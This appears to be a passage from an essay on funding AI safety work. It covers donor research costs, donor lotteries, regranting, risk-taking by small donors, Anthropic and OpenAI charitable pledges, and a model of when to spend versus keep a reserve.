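Donors who do their own research use time they could spend earning money to give away. If a donor could earn $100 an hour and give it away at the bar, which is one unit of good per dollar, 20 hours of research forgoes 2,000 units. If the research finds a project with a corrected value of 1.25 units per dollar, it gains 0.25 units per dollar given, so it is worthwhile only for gifts above $8,000. It gains 12,500 units on a $50,000 gift but only 500 on a $2,000 gift, a quarter of the 2,000 forgone.

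Zvi gives similar advice without the arithmetic. He says people giving a lot by their own standards should investigate properly, and people giving a little should check only as much as is worth the effort. For a gift of a few thousand dollars, adding to a grant that a large funder has recently approved is a good default, because it takes only an hour or two.

A donor lottery makes longer research worthwhile. If ten people with $10,000 each did their own research at the costs above, each would gain 2,500 units and use 2,000 units' worth of time, for a net gain of 500. If they instead pool the money in a lottery, and the winner spends 60 hours on research and finds something worth 1.5 units per dollar, the net gain is 44,000 units, an average of 4,400 per donor. Todd said in 2021 that he would probably enter a donor lottery and, if he won, think hard about whom to trust with the money.

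A donor lottery suits people with money but no special knowledge. If each of the ten donors already knows a promising researcher, nine of them lose the chance to act on that knowledge, and such knowledge was the reason for preferring small donors.

Pooled funds let donors share the work of research without a lottery draw. AI safety donors have a narrower choice of funds than when Todd recommended the Long-Term Future Fund. That fund's successor has no track record yet, and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund has no formal way to donate. Lightcone Commons charges 5% and asks that new funders be seriously considering giving at least $50,000 in a round. The May 2026 essay objects to pooling altogether because it averages away the differences between donors. Averaging loses useful information if donors know different things, but it also removes some of their individual mistakes.

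Regranting keeps more of the local knowledge because the donor chooses a person, who then chooses the projects. Manifund asks for 5% towards its costs, so its regrantors need to beat the bar by only about 5% to make up for the fee. It gave 13 regrantors about $2 million in 2025 and would like to support 35 with $5 million. Donors who trust their own judgement can join as regrantors with their own money. Manifund's *Why self-fund your regranting?* explains that many of the best small grants go to individuals and young groups that aren't registered charities, and that these are awkward to support from a donor-advised fund, a charitable account used by many wealthy donors. Manifund handles the payments and paperwork.

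Choosing a regrantor by past results, as Manifund recommends, is hard because good results may be luck. Suppose 35 regrantors each make ten grants, and every grant has a 5% chance of a big success regardless of who picks it. About three of the regrantors will have two or more successes by luck alone. The reasons a regrantor gave before the outcome was known are better evidence of skill, and Manifund publishes enough of them for donors to read a dozen and judge whether the regrantor noticed things that others missed.

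### How much risk a small donor should take

A donor who cares about the total good done, regardless of who gets the credit, has little reason to avoid a risky grant. The $50,000 seed grant has a 95% chance of achieving almost nothing, but its success or failure would barely change what funders achieve with the roughly $1.85 billion they expect to give in 2026. If that money does 1.85 billion units of good, even a donor who values only percentage changes in the total should subtract only about 80 units for risk from the grant's expected gain of 125,000. A funder considering a single $500 million bet with the same odds couldn't ignore the risk, because the bet would use more than a quarter of the field's money for the year.

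A risky grant is no more dangerous to the donor's finances than a safe one of the same size, because the donor spends the money whether or not the project succeeds.

An adviser to major donors argues that many of them take too much risk with their wealth, keeping it in one company's shares, and too little with their giving, which goes only to the safest charities. The adviser suggests giving about 70% to well-tested work, 20–30% through funds that accept risk, and at most 10% directly to long shots. A reader asked why donors shouldn't give everything to whatever has the highest expected value. The adviser called that defensible but didn't want to recommend it to people without knowing their circumstances. The reader is right about small donors who care only about the total good done, but few people care only about that.

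Most seed grants will fail, which is discouraging. With a 5% success rate, someone who makes one grant a year for ten years has a 60% chance of never backing a big success. They would learn little about their skill from ten failures, because even a good picker with a 10% success rate has a 35% chance of failing ten times in a row, compared with 90% for a poor picker with a 1% rate. They would learn more by comparing reasons and results with other donors.

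The case for accepting risk also assumes that donors choose independently. If a popular blog persuades a thousand people to fund the same kind of project, their mistakes add up as a large funder's would.

A small donor can fund a researcher who is unlikely to succeed while keeping the money for future grants out of AI shares. Todd saw small donors as a kind of insurance because they could step in if a large funder disappeared. But in the kind of AI crash that Chen asked about, a donor with savings in AI shares will have less to give just when other funders are cutting back.

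## Giving before the expected money arrives

Donors who expect much more money for AI safety in 2027 and 2028 can give before that money arrives or wait and give alongside it. If the new money lowers the funding bar, a grant that just meets today's bar does more good than one that just meets the later bar.

### Expected and unexpected money

Suppose existing funders have $1 billion to spend over two years, and new donors will add $3 billion in the second year. Suppose also that returns are logarithmic and the pool of projects stays the same, so marginal value is proportional to 1 divided by the year's spending. If the existing funders spend half of their billion each year, an extra dollar in the first year does seven times as much good as one in the second. If they spend everything in the first year, an extra dollar that year still does three times as much good. Spending $2 billion each year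 would do the most good, but only $1 billion is available in the first year.

In his 2021 essay on small donors, Todd pointed out that growth in funding lowers the value of giving only if it exceeds what donors already expected. If the $3 billion arrives on time, a second-year dollar is worth what donors expected. That dollar is worth 40% less if $5 billion arrives, and three times as much if only $1 billion does. So a donor who already counted on Anthropic's wealth when valuing a grant in 2025 has no reason to lower that value again because the company has listed its shares. But Todd's point is about unexpected changes in funding, so it doesn't remove the gap between the two years in the example, which exists even though everyone expects the $3 billion.

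Donors can narrow the gap by trading with each other. An Anthropic employee who can't sell shares yet could borrow against future giving. The employee could also agree to fund health programmes later if a global health donor funds AI safety this year. Such swaps depend on both people keeping their word, and they are illegal for political contributions.

Grants made now can also make later money more useful. An Associated Press report carried by KSL describes how GiveDirectly, which sends cash to poor households, is preparing for a boom in donations. Its recipients need mobile phones, so in 2026 it secured investments to build a supply chain for many more phones. In AI safety, the shortage is of managers and research leads. Suppose $1 million spent on finding and training such people lets an organisation use $10 million in 2028 at 0.6 units of good per dollar, when the bar has fallen to 0.5.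 That produces 1 million units more than spending the $10 million at the bar, which is as much as the $1 million would have done at a bar of 1 today, but only if the $10 million arrives.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI have pledged

Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026 at $83 each. Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday* values the company at around $1.5 trillion at that price. The table lists the main charitable pledges that depend on Anthropic's shares, along with the OpenAI Foundation's commitment. The values for the fund, the employees and the match come from TechCrunch estimates reported in UA.News' *Anthropic IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity*. Those estimates used a later share price of about $95 and are converted here to the listing price.

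| Pledge | Approximate value | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's seven co-founders, 80% of their equity | $112 billion | Charity, causes mostly unspecified |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, 5% of the company's shares | $70 billion | Public benefit, possibly including help for workers affected by AI |
| Anthropic employees | $20 billion | Causes each employee chooses |
| Anthropic's match for employees' gifts | $46 billion | The same causes |
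| OpenAI Foundation | $25 billion | Health and AI resilience |

If none of the Anthropic pledges overlap, they total about $250 billion, or a sixth of the company. Anthropic gives a slightly higher figure in Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic commits 5 percent of its stock*, saying that roughly 20% of its shares will go to the "public good". Anthropic will add another 2% of its shares to the fund if the price rises to about $124.50.

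These pledges are in shares, most of which can't be sold or given away yet. Mint reports that employees could sell 10% of their shares on the first day and can sell another 35% after the first quarterly results. After that, they must set the number of shares, the price and the date in advance, and many must then wait 60 days before selling. Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry*, citing the prospectus, reports that up to 1.6 billion shares held by employees and some other shareholders become available within 76 days, and up to 3 billion more after the results for early 2027 or on the 180th day (in mid-May), whichever comes first. According to KSL, many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. A gift made in May may not reach a grantee until the autumn, and the grantee then has to hire people. Much of this money is therefore unlikely to produce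 work before 2028.

The OpenAI Foundation is free to give now, but so far it has given away little of what it owns. It had $167 billion in assets at the end of 2025, according to a tax filing obtained by The New York Times and quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). In October 2025, the foundation committed $25 billion without saying when it would spend the money. In March 2026, it promised $1 billion over the next year, according to WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026). At that rate, the $25 billion would last 25 years, and yearly giving would be 0.6% of the foundation's assets.

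The OpenAI Foundation's giving for AI resilience is smaller and harder to measure. The foundation gave away about $41 million in 2025, but Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026) attributes $40.5 million of that year's grants to a programme for community organisations, which leaves almost nothing for AI safety. According to TMTPost's *OpenAI非营利基金会资产达1670亿美元，成为美国资产规模最大的慈善机构*, by early December 2026 the foundation had approved $1 billion in eight months and paid out several hundred million dollars across all causes. In November, Manifund's only figure for AI resilience was still the $130 million or more from June, so there is no public total for what the foundation has paid out in that area.

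Most of the pledged wealth isn't earmarked for AI safety. Anthropic says its safety research will stay inside the company, while the Public Benefit Fund pays for other things. Its example, in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026), is AI's effect on jobs, on which it has already committed $200 million. The fund also can't pay for lobbying or political giving. The OpenAI Foundation's second round of community grants gave $50 million to 163 groups working on local services, the arts and journalism (*Supporting Communities*, OpenAI Foundation, 2026).

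Of these, employees' gifts are the most likely to reach the field. TechCrunch's interviews suggested that much of that money would go to groups linked to effective altruism and to AI safety research. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated in May 2026 that leading American AI companies' valuations could add at least $37 billion a year in intended giving. Even five per cent of that would be $1.85 billion, about as much as all the funders on Manifund's list together expected to give to AI safety in 2026.

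### A model of when to spend

Cook and Corlouer's 2022 model asks how quickly a funder should spend its money if it wants to maximise the chance that AGI goes well. The funder starts with a stock of money, M, which earns a return, r. Each year it spends some on research and some on influence over AI companies, and keeps the rest:

change in M = r × M − research spending − influence spending

Both kinds of spending have the diminishing returns given earlier, with an η of 0.7 for research and 0.8 for influence. Influence also becomes more expensive as other people start competing for it. The model combines the accumulated research and influence into one measure of preparedness, P. If AGI arrives in a given year, the chance that it goes well is

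1 / (1 + e^(−k(P − D)))

Here D is the difficulty of the problem and k determines how sharply the chance rises as preparedness approaches D. This is the S-shaped curve described earlier. The model multiplies that chance by the probability that AGI arrives in that year, applies a 2% yearly discount for other catastrophes, and adds up the results for all years. A computer then searches for the spending schedule with the highest total.

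Cook and Corlouer assumed that funders had $4 billion for AI safety, growing by 20% a year at first and by 8.5% eventually. The table gives the average share of their capital that Cook and Corlouer found funders should spend each year from 2022 to 2030. The figures in brackets show how much better the best schedule did than spending 4% a year forever. For two of the cases, their post gives slightly different spending rates in different places, so the table shows a range.

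| Median date for AGI | Easy problem | Medium problem | Hard problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 25% (+38%) | 30% (+39%) | 35% (+12%) |
| 2040 | 18% (+18%) | 12% (+15%) | 6–8% (+6%) |
| 2050 | 15% (+12%) | 10% (+12%) | 5–9% (+2%) |

Cook and Corlouer thought the field was spending at most 3%, which is lower than every rate in the table. An early AGI date favours faster spending because savings have little time to grow. If the problem is hard and AGI is far away, saving is the better strategy in the model, because early spending barely changes the chance of success and a larger fund could later pay for enough work to raise it steeply.

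An economist who reviewed the model thought its general approach was sound for someone who controls the whole AI safety budget, but found mistakes large enough to make the numbers unreliable. One was that the value of last-minute spending depended on whether the units were dollars or millions of dollars. Cook replied that the main results assumed no last-minute spending, so this error didn't affect them.

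The reviewer's other objection, which matters more in 2026, is that a donor who controls only part of the budget has to predict how other donors will respond, which makes the problem a game with several players. Suppose existing funders hold $20 billion for AI safety and expect others to bring another $20 billion later. If they follow a rule of spending 10% a year, they would spend $2 billion if they count only their own money, but $4 billion, a fifth of what they hold, if they count both. Cook thought treating the field as one big funder was good enough, but that was easier to defend in 2022 than it is now.

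The model also assumes that capital grows in proportion to its current size. Cook and Corlouer acknowledge that this poorly describes new donors arriving with large fortunes. They ran early tests with a steady inflow of new funders and doubted that including it would change their advice much. But a steady inflow is much easier to plan for than $250 billion that depends mostly on one company's share price.

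The model also doesn't limit how fast the field can grow. Returns fall smoothly as spending rises, no matter how quickly. One commenter suspected that much higher spending would do harm, for instance by giving the field a reputation for waste, and wondered whether funders had already paid for every project that seemed worthwhile. The NIH's experience after its budget doubled gives that worry some support.

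I would trust the direction of the result more than any of the percentages.

When Cook and Corlouer wrote, a donor whose median date was 2030 had eight years left. A donor who still holds that median now has four, which should favour faster spending.

### Reasons to give quickly

In September 2026, Coefficient Giving gave two main reasons for speeding up its AI grants. Transformative AI may arrive within the next few years, and organisations need time to prepare for a wave of new money that may also arrive. Coefficient admits it is unclear how much money will come or when.

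The first reason holds even if no new donors appear. If AI has a 15% chance each year of advancing so far that further grants are useless, money held back for two years loses 28% of its expected value. The second reason, preparing for later money, applies mostly to grants that build capacity, such as training and hiring, and not to a one-off research paper.

One writer, advising a couple on their giving, understood that certain AI safety groups would trade several dollars in two years for one dollar today. The writer named no groups, and any organisation short of cash might say the same. The claim can be checked against Chuzeville's scenario, in which the funding target for 2028 is $6.84 billion, 3.7 times Manifund's total for 2026. With logarithmic returns and a fixed pool of projects, a dollar in 2026 is then worth 3.7 dollars in 2028. If returns diminish more slowly (η = 0.5), it is worth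 1.9. With logarithmic returns and a pool that grows by 60% a year, it is worth only 1.4. A ratio of three or more therefore requires most of the scenario's money to arrive and the supply of good projects to grow slowly.

The May 2026 essay that urged small donors to take bolder risks also urged them to give early. It argued that political opportunities close, new people need time to learn the field, and whoever sets the terms of a debate first has lasting influence. These arguments are strongest for work with a deadline. The American midterm elections, one of the essay's examples, are now over, so no later gift can affect them. Anthropic's listing was also closer than the essay predicted, so early donors may have less time before the new money arrives than its author thought.

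### Reasons to keep a reserve

Pledged money can disappear before it is given. Cook and Corlouer's model starts with $4 billion for AI safety. In October 2022 they estimated that the effective altruism community had $32.3 billion, of which $17 billion belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX, and they assumed that about 15% of the community's money would go to AI safety. FTX failed the next month. Without Bankman-Fried's money, the same share came to only $2.3 billion.

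Anthropic is a very different company, but its pledges also depend on a share price. If the price halves, the co-founders' $112 billion becomes $56 billion. Donors may also keep their shares for years or move them into donor-advised funds, where the money can stay until they choose a charity. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told the Associated Press that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe". But Adam Nash, who runs the donor-advised fund provider Daffy, expects people working in AI to give sooner than earlier generations did. He sells accounts to such donors, though he also sees how they use them.

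Waiting can improve a donor's choices. Someone who gives in 2028 will know which organisations founded in 2026 hired well and which research directions failed, but only because other donors paid for the attempts. If everyone waited, donors would have much less to learn from.

A reserve is also useful if a clear warning comes shortly before AGI. In Cook and Corlouer's model, being able to spend 10% of the money in the last six months raised the measure of success by 36%, and being able to spend 20% in the last year raised it by 56%. These figures are uncertain because the error the reviewer found affects this part of the model. They also depend on the field being able to use the money within months, which seems unlikely for anything that requires hiring but might be possible for computing power.

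### How likely failure has to be

Suppose a dollar does 1 unit of good today. A donor who waits two years earns 10% after inflation. If the new money arrives, the bar falls to 0.5. If it never comes, existing funders will have spent much of their money and good projects will go short, so the next dollar does 1.5 units. Let p be the chance that the money never comes. A saved dollar is then worth

1.1 × (0.5 × (1 − p) + 1.5 × p) = 0.55 + 1.1p

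This equals 1 when p is 41%. The donor should give now if p is lower than that and wait if it is higher. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change to the example | Break-even chance that the money never comes |
|---|---|
| None | 41% |
| The bar falls to 0.25 if the money comes | 53% |
| A dollar does 2 units if the money never comes | 27% |
| A grant today adds 0.2 units of capacity if the money comes | 50% |
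| Waiting makes the donor's choices 20% better | 26% |
| There is a 20% chance that grants in two years are too late | 64% |

"Never comes" means that too little new money reaches AI safety to lower the bar. Since 1% of the Anthropic pledges would be $2.5 billion, this would probably happen only if there were a crash or many of the new donors lost interest in the subject. A chance above 41% that the money never comes seems too high, but 26% is possible, so a donor who expects to learn a lot by waiting could reasonably save. In an intermediate case, where new money and new projects grow together and the bar stays at 1, the saved dollar is worth 1.1, so waiting is better by just the interest earned.

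The example also assumes that the savings are safe. If the donor keeps them in AI shares, and the crash that stops the new money also cuts each saved dollar to 40 cents, the saved dollar does 0.6 units in the bad case and 0.55 in the good one. Giving now is then better whatever the chance of failure. Large funders have the same problem. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic, and according to KSL, he and Tuna have moved their stake into a nonprofit. Those shares would lose value just when the field needed a reserve.

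A large funder can spend part of its money now and save the rest. In the earlier example, the existing funders have $1 billion and expect other donors to bring $3 billion. If there is a 20% chance that the $3 billion never arrives, then with logarithmic returns and no interest, the existing funders do best by spending $800 million in the first year and keeping $200 million. If the chance is 50%, they should keep about $360 million. These reserves are large partly because the example assumes the field has no other money in the second year if the $3 billion doesn't arrive. If other sources supply $200 million every year, the best reserve at a 20% chance of failure falls to $100 million.

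Once the large funders hold the right reserve, an extra dollar does as much expected good in either year, so a small donor loses little by giving in the wrong year. Timing matters more if the large funders hold too much or too little. In 2026 Coefficient had too few staff to spend as fast as it wanted, which suggests it was saving more than it would have chosen. That is a reason for a small donor who already knows of a good project to give now.
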